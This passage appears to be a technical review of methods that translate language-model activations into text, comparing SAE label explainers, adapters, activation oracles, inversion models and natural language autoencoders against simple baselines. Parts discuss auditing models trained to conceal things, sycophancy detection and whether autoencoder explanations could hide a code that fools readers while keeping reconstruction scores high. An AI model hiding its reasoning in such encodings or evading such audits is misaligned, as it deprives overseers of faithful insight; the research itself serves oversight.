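The explainer's advantage is larger when labels are scarce. With 1,024 labelled features per layer, or 0.8% of the training set, the Llama explainer's judge score was about 54, which is 71% of its final score. Copying scored about 32 (55% of its final score), and Qwen scored about 25 (35%). Both were worse than SelfIE, which needs no labels and scored 40.1.

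The baseline share of copying rises from about 0.59 to 0.77 as the training set grows, as expected, since a larger set is more likely to contain a close neighbour. But the explainer comes within about four points of copying with all the labels when it is trained on only 0.8% of them.

Li and colleagues describe this as a roughly hundredfold saving. That is right if the full set has about 131,000 features per layer, as the 0.8% implies, but elsewhere the paper gives 32,000 per layer, which would make the saving about 32-fold. Either saving is useful. Choi and colleagues paid about $0.046 per neuron for their labels. At that price, labelling 1,024 features per layer across 31 layers would cost about $1,500, and labelling 131,000 per layer would cost about $190,000.

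### A stronger retrieval baseline

Copying the label of the nearest feature by inner product is about the simplest form of retrieval. A fair comparison would include a retrieval method developed with some of the effort that went into the explainer.

Choosing the nearest feature by inner product favours long vectors. Suppose the training set contained the recipe direction at twice its usual length, as (1.2, 1.6). The new direction (0.98, 0.2) points close to "city names", with an inner product of 0.98, but its inner product with "recipes" would be about 1.5, so copying would return the wrong label. Cosine similarity divides the inner product by both lengths and would return "city names". If the training directions are all equally long, both rules choose the same neighbour.

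Using several neighbours could help more. A language model could write one description from the labels of the ten nearest features. For the activation (5, 4), the two nearest features are "recipes" and "city names", which together are the right answer. For full activations, a more direct method is to list the labels of the strongest active features. This requires no search, because the SAE already splits each activation into its active features. The results table includes neither baseline.

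It is less clear that more neighbours would help for held-out features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) argues that SAEs often split related content over several similar features, and uses cosine similarity to collect them. If so, the neighbours' labels should complement each other. But in examples from *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026), the features closest in direction did not always share a topic. They had similar scores on a measure of abstractness, so a summary of their labels might be too vague or wrong.

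Near-duplicates are a bigger concern because they can raise the explainer's score as well as the baseline's. Each layer of a language model adds to the activation it receives instead of replacing it, so a feature held out in layer 12 may have a near copy from layer 11 or 13 in the training set. Consistent with this, the judge's scores on held-out features were 4.6 points higher when the baseline searched all layers instead of one. But the larger pool of candidates may explain some of that gain, and the wider search brought no gain on Gemma.

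Li and colleagues don't describe a step that removes near-duplicates. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts features from different training runs as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, and that threshold could also serve to identify near-duplicates here. It is far above the level expected by chance, since two random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in absolute value.

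The cleanest test would remove every training feature above the threshold and retrain the explainer. Without retraining, researchers could instead group the 1,550 test features by similarity to their nearest training feature and score both methods on each group. If the explainer still does well on features without close neighbours while copying fails, it has learned something general about directions. If both fail on those features, the explainer also depends on having a near copy in the training set.

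### An adapter with 4,097 parameters

Fine-tuning changes a large model to do this job, and much less may be enough. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, left Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct unchanged and trained only an adapter, a small function that alters a vector h before it enters the prompt:

f(h) = α·h + b

Here α is a single number that sets the scale, and b is a bias vector of 4,096 numbers that is the same for every feature. They also tried simpler and more complex adapters on Llama Scope features. The loss is the same as before, averaged over the tokens of each label.

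| Adapter | Parameters | Loss on held-out features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.83 |
| Scale only | 1 | 4.54 |
| Scale and bias | 4,097 | 1.79 |
| Scale, bias and a rank-64 matrix | 528,000 | 1.62 |
| Full matrix and bias | 16.8 million | 1.74 |

A loss of 4.83 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.8% for each correct token, and a loss of 1.79 to about 17%. Adding the bias lowers the loss by about 2.75, which is roughly 85% of the best adapter's total gain.

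The full matrix overfitted badly, with a loss of 0.64 on the training labels and 1.74 on held-out features. Pepper and colleagues compare it to a lookup table. SAE directions spread over nearly all 4,096 dimensions, so a full matrix can memorise a separate output for each training feature. Its held-out loss was still slightly lower than that of the 4,097-parameter adapter, but the rank-64 version did better than the full matrix with about 3% of its parameters.

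Near-duplicates could affect these numbers too. The features come from two SAEs of different sizes for the same layer, and the two SAEs probably learned many of the same directions. Unless the split kept near-duplicates together, some held-out features have a near copy in the training set.

The small adapter is also a useful baseline for fine-tuning. Pepper and colleagues trained an activation oracle, the kind of verbalizer Karvonen and colleagues introduced, on another set of SAE features. In generation scoring, 62.3% of the texts written from the oracle's labels activated the right feature, compared with 59.2% for the small adapter and 36.4% for untrained SelfIE. With SelfIE as the floor, the adapter's baseline share is 0.88. Li and colleagues do not compare their explainer with an adapter this small, so it is unclear how much of the explainer's lead over SelfIE required fine-tuning.

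### Label style and content

The bias carries no information about any particular feature, so a sceptic might conclude that the adapter has mostly learned what labels look like. Some evidence supports this. When Pepper and colleagues replaced the feature's vector with zeros, leaving only the bias, the model produced "references to specific locations and their characteristics", which reads like an ordinary SAE label even though there was no feature to describe. Given the same zeros, an adapter trained on Wikipedia topics produced the Russian composer of *Eugene Onegin*.

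In another experiment, they trained an adapter on labels in capital letters. With the feature's vector scaled to 0.5, every output was in capitals, but only 13% of the texts written from these labels activated the feature. At a scale of 2.1, 80% of outputs were in capitals and 43% of the texts activated the feature. The bias appears to set the format, while the vector supplies most of the specific meaning.

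A test on topics shows that the method does extract information from activations. Pepper and colleagues ran the prompt "Tell me about [topic]" for 49,637 Wikipedia topics, recorded an activation for each, and subtracted the average over all topics. The adapter then described held-out topics from these vectors alone, and the researchers searched nearly 50,000 topics for the best match to each description. With six attempts per topic, the 4,097-parameter adapter ranked the right topic first 79.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% for untrained SelfIE.

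A constant description could not do this, because it can match only one topic best. Copying the nearest training topic would also fail, because the right answer is never in the training set. The vectors must therefore contain information about the topic, and the bias helps the model put it into words. The bias can still account for most of the improvement in loss, probably because much of a typical label is predictable phrasing.

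For SAE labels, we still don't know how much of the improvement comes from style. Researchers could measure this with a constant-input control, replacing every feature's vector with the same constant, such as zeros or the average vector, retraining the bias, and scoring the result on the held-out labels. If this control's loss were 2.5, about 2.3 of the small adapter's 3.0-point improvement would come from style and 0.7 from content. The paper's appendix shows the outputs for a zero vector but gives no loss, success rate or topic recall for them.

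Shuffling the vectors would be a worse way to isolate style, because a wrong vector leads to a specific wrong label, which can have a higher loss than a generic one. A constant-input control would also be useful in Li and colleagues' experiment, where it would show how many points the judge gives a label that merely sounds right.

Pepper and colleagues did run a good control for another advantage, which is that the adapter has several labels to choose from. It produces six candidate labels per feature. A first round of scoring selects one, and a second round scores that label again. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama, the best adapter's labels reached a success rate of 69.7%, against 50.0% for the stored labels. The control applied the same selection to the stored label and five rewordings of it, and reached 60.4%. Having six wordings to choose from therefore accounts for about half of the adapter's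 lead. On Gemma, this control scored 39.1% and the best adapter 38.9%.

Their most ambitious test is whether the adapter can recover reasoning steps that a model does not write down. Given "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", Llama answers "Athens" without mentioning Plato. The adapter recovered the missing name for 91.0% of 500 such prompts, compared with 85.6% for trained linear probes and 56.4% for untrained SelfIE. The criterion is generous, since only one of about 6,400 descriptions per prompt has to be correct. Pepper and colleagues kept only prompts for which Llama could give the missing name when asked directly, so a model that simply read the prompt should get nearly all of them right.

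## Models that answer questions about activations, against a reader of the input text

A language model can work out the answers to many verbalizer tests from the input text alone, as in the test about Plato. On the usual fact questions, this text-only baseline does about as well as a trained verbalizer or better. But verbalizers have produced a few results that a reader of the text could not match, most of them in small tests.

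### From an activation to an answer

Take again the text about the United States and the question about the country's currency.

With *Patchscopes*, a researcher takes one activation from the target model, usually at the last token of the text. They then run a separate prompt, such as "The name of the currency is", through a verbalizer model, and replace its activation at one position and one layer with the target's. The verbalizer, often a copy of the target with no further training, continues the sentence. Nobody knows in advance which layer will work best, so researchers usually try every layer of the verbalizer and count the question as answered if any output contains the right answer. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, that is 32 attempts per question.

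*LatentQA*, by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, is the dataset behind latent interpretation tuning, and verbalizers trained on it are often called LatentQA too. The target model reads a conversation that starts with an instruction to adopt a personality. The researchers record the activations of all tokens at one layer, insert them into an early layer of the verbalizer, and ask a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" They know the right answer from the instruction, and they train the verbalizer to make that answer more probable.

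Karvonen and colleagues built their activation oracles on this method. The oracle's prompt gives the number of the layer, then one placeholder token for each activation, then a question. In its second layer, the oracle adds each activation v to its own activation h at the matching placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5, and adding v = (0, 10) gives (3, 4) + 5 · (0, 1) = (3, 9). A v of (0, 0.1) would give the same result, so users don't have to search for the right vector length, as they do with untrained methods such as SelfIE.

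The training set has about a million examples of three kinds. Some are LatentQA questions, some are yes-or-no versions of seven classification tasks, such as whether a film review is positive, and about 600,000 are context prediction. In context prediction, the oracle gets the activations of 1 to 20 consecutive tokens and must produce up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. This task needs no human labels, so Karvonen and colleagues compare its role to that of pre-training in language models. It also gives the oracle a lot of practice in recovering text from activations.

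### Six kinds of fact

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, a revision of their September 2025 paper, Millicent Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran the text-only baseline on six tasks from earlier work on verbalizers. (They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who trained explainers on feature labels.) Each item has a subject, a relation and an object, such as the United States, currency and dollar. The target is given a text about the subject, and the verbalizer has to name the object within 20 tokens.

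The target and the verbalizer were copies of the same model, either Llama-3.1-8B or Ministral-8B. The baseline was the same model without extra training, and it received the input text and the question.

| Task | Items | Llama, LatentQA | Llama, text only | Ministral, LatentQA | Ministral, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 128 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Country of a dish | 36 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
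| Athlete's position | 1,344 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Athlete's sport | 1,088 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Company behind a product | 864 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Constellation of a star | 176 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Average of the six tasks | | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

If the floor is 0, the baseline share is 1.0 on Llama and 1.1 on Ministral. The true floor is probably higher, because a model could guess some sports from the question alone. A higher floor would not lower either share.

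One result in the verbalizer's favour is not visible in the averages. On Llama, LatentQA beats the text reader by 7 and 8 points on the two athlete tasks, and both differences are statistically significant. These tasks contain two thirds of all items, so if every item counts equally, LatentQA leads by 0.71 to 0.66 on Llama, though it still trails by 0.66 to 0.69 on Ministral. The lead could come from something in the activations, or more simply from LatentQA training, which teaches a model to answer briefly. An ordinary chat model may use up its 20 tokens before it answers, a handicap that Millicent Li and colleagues observe in a later experiment. Testing a text reader with the same question-answering training would show how much this handicap matters here.

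Patchscopes averaged only 0.38 on Llama and 0.27 on Ministral, despite its many attempts per question. Its scores are also unstable. When the researchers reran the Llama experiment with the jobs in a different order, the average rose to 0.49.

Millicent Li and colleagues argue that a verbalizer with access to privileged information should beat a text reader with the same weights. But if both models can already name the currency, the information stored in the target model adds nothing.

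### Reconstructing the text first

Millicent Li and colleagues then tested whether text inversion could explain the scores. They trained a model on 8.8 million passages from a web search dataset to reproduce a text from its activations at layer 15. They ran this inverter on the activations from the six tasks, then gave an ordinary Llama the reconstructed text and the question, but not the activations.

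Reconstructions from the activations of all tokens were nearly perfect, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share. Answers based on these reconstructions averaged 0.64, the same as LatentQA and answers based on the original text. Inversion would therefore be enough to match LatentQA's average score, although the experiment cannot show that LatentQA works by inversion.

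A single activation gives a much worse reconstruction, with a BLEU score of 13 at best. For example, "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" was reconstructed as "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". Both are soccer stadiums, so a question about the sport would still get the right answer. This may be why answers based on these poor reconstructions averaged about 0.3. Patchscopes averaged about 0.1 with activations from the same layer, but 0.38 across layers.

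### The target's knowledge or the verbalizer's

To test whether an answer draws on information learned by the target model or by the verbalizer, researchers need a target trained on facts the verbalizer has not learned. Millicent Li and colleagues made one by fine-tuning Llama on PersonaQA, their dataset of biographies of and interviews with invented people. Each person has a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. The verbalizers were not trained on these texts.

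In the plain version, the facts about each person fit their name. For example, Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes biryani. LatentQA got the country right 72% of the time, but a text reader with no knowledge of these people got 36%, because a name often suggests a person's country.

In the shuffled version, Mohammad Aziz comes from France instead of Pakistan and likes Argentine barbecue, so his name no longer helps in guessing the answers. LatentQA's accuracy on board games fell from 42% to 1%, and it scored 8% or less on food, drink, music and sport. Patchscopes still got 24% on sports and 27% on board games, which the researchers attribute to its many attempts and the small number of popular sports and games. The verbalizers' answers matched the original facts more often than the shuffled ones, even though the model whose activations they read had learned the shuffled facts.

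In the fantasy version, both the people and the facts are made up. For example, Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria. Every method scored zero on every attribute in this version.

The 2025 version of the paper checks whether the activations contain these facts. On a larger fantasy dataset, a linear probe reached 25% on people it had not seen in training, compared with 10% for guessing. LatentQA scored zero, even with a verbalizer trained on the same kind of invented biographies. But the probe's task was easier. It was trained on about 2,600 labelled activations and picked one of at most ten known answers, while the verbalizer had to generate a word like "Veloria" without a list of options. Giving the verbalizer the same options would make the comparison fairer.

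The 2026 version concludes more cautiously that verbalizers may be able to describe knowledge that fine-tuning added to the target, but perhaps only if they have similar knowledge themselves. A verbalizer that has knowledge the target lacks will make up answers from its own knowledge.

### What the activation oracles added

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles mostly on information that is absent from the input text. Their main evidence comes from four auditing tasks, in which the auditor has to find out what the target model learned in fine-tuning. They report that their best oracles matched or beat earlier methods that had access to the target's internals on all four tasks, and were the best method of any kind on three.

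Three of these tasks use models that conceal something. In the fourth, the target was fine-tuned to give, for example, risky financial advice. The oracle received the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on the same harmless prompt, along with the question "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" A second model read the oracle's answer and guessed the subject of the fine-tuning. The guesses averaged 2 out of 5, the score for naming the right subject. An earlier method, the activation difference lens, scored the same but needs tuning over about 100 runs for each task. Both did slightly better than methods that only talk to the model. Text inversion cannot explain this result, because the harmless prompt contains no hint of financial advice.

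They also rebuilt PersonaQA with shuffled facts for 100 people. The target's input was "My name is" followed by a name, and the oracle answered questions about that person. Accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained copy of the model to about 14% for the full oracle. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, but the extra training data made no clear difference for that model.

The 14% is low compared with the targets' accuracy of more than 80% when they were asked directly. But their accuracy fell to nearly chance when the same facts came up in yes-or-no questions, so the activations may not contain the facts in a form that is easy to read.

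The untrained copy is also an imperfect baseline, because a trained oracle has learned to give short answers and may guess better for that reason alone. Giving the oracle the activations for a different person would be a better control. Many of the facts apply to only three to five of the 100 people, so a constant guess would often be right about 3% to 5% of the time. If that holds for most attributes, the oracles did read something that was never in the text.

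### Identical words, different problems

Fine-tuning had given all of these targets an unusual fact or habit. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested the released oracle for Qwen3-32B on the ordinary model, using three tasks in which recovering the input text should not help.

In one task, the target works on a problem that may lack necessary information. For example, the complete version gives the length and width of a swimming pool, and the incomplete version gives only its area. From 25 such pairs, the researchers collected 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to". They also made the target produce a phrase from its work on the complete problem while working on the incomplete one. The oracle then had to judge whether the target was missing information, using activations from the same words in the two situations.

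| Problem | Source of the words | Oracle reports missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Target's own work | 59% |
| Incomplete | Target's own work | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from work on the complete problem | 57% |

When the words were identical, the oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases. It also reported missing information in more than half of the cases where nothing was missing, and it never identified what was missing.

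This is good evidence that the oracle's verdicts depended on the words, but weaker evidence that it missed information in the activations, because the activations at "That means we only need to" may contain no trace of the missing dimensions. Training a probe to distinguish the two sets of activations would test whether that information was there. The 54 phrases also come from only 25 pairs of problems, so they are not fully independent.

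In a second task, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem just before the target wrote it. It repeatedly output "10" or "12", even when the answer was 138 or −8369. The oracle also failed on 1 + 1, though on the harder problems the target may not have computed the answer by that point. Jakkli and colleagues did not check whether the right number was among the oracle's next most likely answers.

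The remaining task was to detect sycophancy, the tendency to give the answer that the user seems to want. The researchers chose questions on which a hint about the user's preference reliably changed Qwen's answer but never appeared in its written reasoning. They scored the oracle by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen sycophantic case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. The oracle reached 0.60 with the activations of the whole response, and a probe on the same activations reached 0.77. But the probe was scored on its own training data, so its result is probably too high.

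The test set had only ten questions with the hint and ten without. If each question supplies one case, the standard error of the oracle's AUC is about 0.13, so the true value could be anywhere from chance to quite good. Bauer and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.83 on their own version of the task, where the original oracle kept answering "No". They attribute low scores like those of Jakkli and colleagues largely to this bias toward "No". The bias explains a low accuracy, but it explains a low AUC only if the AUC was computed from the final yes-or-no answers instead of their probabilities. A text-only score would also be useful, since a reader of the reasoning might detect sycophancy too.

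The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends two standard checks for new oracles: testing them on tasks that text inversion cannot solve, and running them without activations. The second check is needed because an oracle is a capable language model and can sometimes answer from its own knowledge.

### Why did the model change its mind?

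Reasoning models write out their steps and sometimes backtrack, often with the word "Wait". Knowing why they backtrack would be useful, and an oracle should have an advantage on an open question like this over a probe, which is limited to a fixed set of answers.

Jakkli and colleagues collected 2,300 such turns from Qwen3-32B's work on arithmetic problems, choosing ones whose reason was not obvious from the preceding text. The oracle got the activations of a few tokens around the turn and answered three questions, such as whether the model was uncertain about something and, if so, what. About 10% of its answers, or 230, were correct and specific. The researchers then removed the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text, which left about 100, or just under 5%.

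Some of those 100 may be lucky guesses. There are few reasons to recheck a calculation, so a judge will accept some guesses as correct. Running the oracle on activations from a different problem would show how many of the 100 are guesses.

The oracle did better than a language model given only the same few tokens. In a comparison on 181 cases, that model got none right, which is unsurprising if its only input is ". Wait". It got 51 right when the original problem was added to its input.

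To find out what the oracle was reading, the researchers edited the target's earlier reasoning so that the target backtracked for a different reason, but kept the tokens where it backtracked the same. In one example, the target was checking that 17 × 23 is 391. It originally used an algebraic identity, and the oracle's answer mentioned algebraic identities. In the edited version, the target had checked only the last digit, and the oracle's answer described uncertainty about the result "beyond the last digit".

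The result is less impressive than it looks because the edited text mentioned the "units digit" just before the turn. The oracle updated its answer correctly in 8 of 15 edited cases, each time repeating a keyword from the immediately preceding text. It did not update its answer in 5 cases, and in 2 it gave a new but wrong reason.

The oracle recovered the keywords from the activations of the tokens that followed them, without receiving the activations of the keywords, so it was using the activations. But a person with the transcript could read the keywords.

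Many other answers were too vague to be wrong. A language-model judge classed 49.4% of 77 answers on a mixed set of problems as generic, such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations". Some of the specific answers were badly wrong. On a problem about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle answered that the model was considering the number of eggs laid by two hens.

Readers can't tell from the oracle's wording which answers to trust. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes the output as plain text "with no sign of certainty". Bauer and colleagues suggest asking the same question several times and keeping only the answers most samples agree on. This should remove many randomly invented answers, but probably not a consistent mistake like the repeated "10" and "12".

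### Where the oracles beat a text reader

Jakkli and colleagues also found three tasks on which the oracle did better than a language model with only text.

The first was a multiple-choice version of the backtracking question, with four possible reasons to choose from. The oracle was right 66% of the time, while a language model that saw only the words at the turn was right 47% of the time. Guessing would score 25%, so the baseline share is about 0.5. With only 15 questions, the gap is 10 right answers against 7, which could easily be due to chance. The text reader was also at a disadvantage, because it saw ". Wait" and none of the reasoning before it.

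Predicting nearby tokens gave a clearer result:

| Prediction | Oracle, F1 | Text reader, F1 | Baseline share, floor of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 38% | 29.8% | 0.78 |
| Previous token | 45% | 19.5% | 0.43 |

The next token is fairly easy to guess from the current ones, so the text reader does almost as well as the oracle. The previous token is harder to guess, and the oracle scores more than twice as high as the text reader. The oracle can therefore recover information about earlier text from the activations. Most of its training examples taught it to do this, and this ability makes the other results hard to interpret.

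For the third result, the researchers added a "pirate" direction to the target's activations at different strengths, a technique called steering. At a strength of 0.5, the target said "Ahoy, matey!" At 0.15, its reply was nearly identical to its normal one, and a language model that read the reply detected nothing unusual, but the oracle described the target as "contemplating the mysteries of the sea".

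No reader of the text could have done this, because the text did not yet contain the information. But this result covers a single concept, and steering changes a model artificially. It adds the same vector at every step, which may be much easier to detect than a thought that arises naturally. Jakkli and colleagues suspect that narrow fine-tuning has a similar effect, which would explain why oracles do so well on specially prepared models. Karvonen and colleagues had anticipated this and mixed ordinary chat data into the fine-tuning to weaken the traces it leaves.

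### Questions that resist inversion

Bauer and colleagues tried to fix the oracles by changing their training data. They think many LatentQA questions are hard to answer from activations, so the dataset rewards text inversion and guessing. They propose that the activations should plausibly contain the answer to each question, and that text inversion alone should not be enough to find it.

To build such questions, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a piece of the target's reasoning in two. Sonnet then wrote a question about the second part that was meant to be hard to answer from the first part's text but might be answerable from its activations. For example, the first part might end just before the target abandons an approach, and the question might be what it does next. The oracle learns to answer from the first part's activations. Sonnet judged which questions were hard to answer from the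 text, so some may still be easy for a good reader.

They also released AObench, a suite of eleven tests. Several, including those for sycophancy, missing information and arithmetic, come from Jakkli and colleagues. Others measure vagueness, made-up details, and whether an answer changes when identical tokens come from different contexts. The suite adjusts scores so that guessing gives 0.

The new questions alone raised the average score of an oracle for Qwen3-8B from 0.244 to 0.310. The full recipe also uses text written by the target itself for context prediction, activations from five neighbouring layers, and a stronger injection, and it reached 0.435. The score for avoiding vagueness rose from 0.076 to 0.205, which is still low. Bauer and colleagues call the capability gains marginal and say the new oracles are mainly more pleasant to use. The oracles they trained on narrow tasks matched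 linear probes but never clearly beat them.

AObench adjusts scores for guessing but not for what a reader could score from the input text alone, so some of the improvement from 0.244 to 0.435 could come from better text inversion. The test with identical tokens protects best against this, and Bauer and colleagues report a significant improvement on it.

The backtracking evaluation did compare an oracle with a text reader. The original oracle's explanations scored 1.26 out of 5 when it had only the last token's activation, and 2.10 when it had the last 50. An ordinary Qwen3-8B with the full text scored about as well as the oracle with 20 tokens, and below the oracle with 50. The effect of token count helps explain the poor results of Jakkli and colleagues, whose oracle received activations from only a few tokens at each turn.

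But the text reader in that comparison was not trained on such questions, whereas the oracle was. A fairer baseline is a copy of the model that is trained on the same examples and gets all the preceding text instead of the activations. Bauer and colleagues mention in a footnote that they trained one early in the project and that it performed similarly to the oracle, but they are not confident enough in this run to present it as strong evidence. This comparison still matters most for their method, because the activations at a given point depend only on the text so far and the model's weights, so a copy of the model with the same text can compute them itself.

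### Inversion on purpose

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, take the opposite approach and use text inversion as their method. Their system reconstructs a text of up to 64 tokens from a single activation, taken at the text's last token. A separate model then answers questions from that reconstruction alone. Users can read the reconstruction, so when an answer is wrong, they can see whether the inverter lost the information or the second model misread it.

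The inverter first learns to reproduce the original text, then goes through several rounds of preference training. In each round, it writes eight reconstructions of each training text, a scoring system ranks them, and training makes the better ones more probable. The ranking depends on whether another model can answer a question about the main point and one about a detail, and on whether names and numbers match the original.

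The researchers compared this system with question-trained verbalizers on 1,560 texts, including Wikipedia passages, news and chat messages. They retrained the other verbalizers on the same data. The scores below are averages over main-point and detail questions. UAV is an earlier question-trained verbalizer from the same team.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B as target | Mistral-Small-24B as target |
|---|---|---|
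| Patchscopes | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Activation oracle | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| LatentQA | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| UAV | 0.49 | – |
| Inverter, reproduction only | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Inverter, with preference training | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-4B as inverter, with preference training | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The inverter trained only to reproduce text, with no questions in its training, is the closest thing here to a simple baseline. With a floor of 0, its baseline share against the best question-trained verbalizer is 0.93 on Llama and 0.92 on Mistral. After preference training, the shares rise to 1.24 and 1.14. Even a small Qwen model that shares no weights with the target does better than the target's own verbalizers.

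The lead after preference training may be partly an artefact. The same model, Qwen3-32B, answers the questions from the reconstructions, judges the answers, and supplied the scores for preference training. The inverter could therefore learn to produce text that this particular judge scores highly. The question-trained verbalizers were not trained on the judge's scores, and they produced their own answers with smaller models. Preference training also made the reconstructions nearly twice as long and much more repetitive. After four rounds on Llama, 28% of the outputs were so repetitive that at least half of their four-word sequences were repeats.

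All the questions are about the input text, so this comparison cannot reveal privileged access. It shows that getting text-based answers out of an activation does not require training on questions. Training of any kind may be unnecessary. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) have a language-model agent search a large database of stored activations for ones similar to the new one, a more elaborate version of copying the nearest label. Their scoring gives at most 1 point out of 5 to a description that would fit most documents in the collection. Zhao and colleagues describe this retrieval method but do not include it in their comparison.

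Zhao and colleagues also tested the Llama systems on 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes, a kind of text that was not in the training data. They measured a floor by having the answering model guess without any text, and a ceiling by giving it the original sentence. The question-trained verbalizers invented a patient's name in 87% to 99% of cases and got it right in at most 9%. The inverter after preference training invented a name in 10% of cases and got it right in 3%. It got the patient's sex right in 70% of cases, exactly the floor, while the question-trained verbalizers were almost always right. The inverter recovered the summary's key medical finding in 12% of cases, and the others did so in 4% or fewer. With the original sentence, the answering model got every name, age, sex and finding right.

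## Natural language autoencoders, against the transcript and shuffled explanations

Zhao and colleagues trained their inverter to reproduce the input text. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) is instead trained to describe an activation well enough for a second model to rebuild it from the description alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and used it to examine Claude models before their release. These explanations are a poor substitute for the transcript when it comes to the details of a conversation, but they can reveal a secret that the transcript does not contain.

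### Training on reconstruction

An NLA consists of a verbalizer and a reconstructor, which both start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives one activation h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs explaining it. The reconstructor receives only the explanation and outputs a vector ĥ. Reinforcement learning trains the verbalizer to write explanations that lead to accurate reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns to produce a ĥ closer to h.

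The score is the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the mean of all activations. The formula has a built-in baseline, because a reconstructor that outputs h̄ for every explanation scores 0. A perfect reconstructor scores 1. If the activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean, and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

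Training began with summaries because the verbalizer would otherwise write nonsense. Claude Opus 4.5 read excerpts that broke off at a random point and listed the features a language model would use to predict the next words. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activation at the break, and the reconstructor learned to predict the activation from the summaries. This stage typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning then raised to between 0.6 and 0.8.

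### Text summaries as a baseline

Opus wrote its summaries without access to the activations, so they contain only what a reader could write from the text. The summary stage is therefore a rough text-only baseline for FVE. On Gemma-3-27B, FVE was 0.38 before reinforcement learning and 0.71 after it, so the baseline share was 0.54. Given the ranges for all models, the share could be anywhere from 0.38 to 0.67.

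These shares probably understate what a text summary can do. The verbalizer had to predict each summary from a single activation, so it will have lost some of the detail in Opus's version. The reconstructor also kept training during reinforcement learning, so part of the later gain may come from a better reconstructor instead of better explanations. A fairer baseline would give Opus's own summaries to a reconstructor with the same amount of training.

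*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports on Anurin's audit of the publicly released NLAs. Anurin found that a different model's reconstructor could use the explanations, but lost roughly 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Anurin attributes much of the trained NLAs' reconstruction quality to "common-sense summaries of the preceding prompt".

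Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether the explanations contain facts that the activation should encode, such as a user's occupation. Scores on five such tests rose during training, though one rose only from 83% to 86%. They acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably score high on all five, so they use the tests only to compare NLAs with each other.

Models first trained only to reproduce the preceding tokens were often as useful for building activation oracles as NLA verbalizers, and they took less compute to train. Verbalizers fine-tuned to answer questions did better than a model with no practice in reading activations. But more reinforcement learning did not reliably help, and the verbalizer from the summary stage sometimes beat later versions.

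### Why reconstruction cannot certify meaning

A verbalizer could write "dog" when the activation represents a cat and "cat" when it represents a dog. If the reconstructor has learned the same swap, it produces the same reconstructions as it would if the labels were correct. The FVE does not change, but a person who reads the explanations will mistake cats for dogs and dogs for cats.

Denamganaï proves the general version. Let σ be any one-to-one relabelling of texts. The verbalizer applies σ to each explanation, and the reconstructor undoes it before reading:

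reconstruct(σ⁻¹(σ(explanation))) = reconstruct(explanation)

The reconstruction is the same for every σ, so no FVE, however high, can guarantee that the words have their ordinary meanings.

Real NLAs start from English summaries, so a wholesale swap is unlikely. However, Zhang and Turner (2026) found in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* that training does little to correct false statements either. They started one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B from deliberately implausible summaries. By Denamganaï's account, it reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for the standard version. Treating the implausible version as the baseline gives a share of 0.97, yet a language-model judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible. The judge found 21% of the standard version's claims plausible before reinforcement learning and 7.6% afterwards.

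Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a hidden code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French before reconstruction. The FVE fell only slightly, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. These tests would probably not detect the swap of cats and dogs, because a reconstructor that can process French could decode "chien" the same way it decodes "dog".

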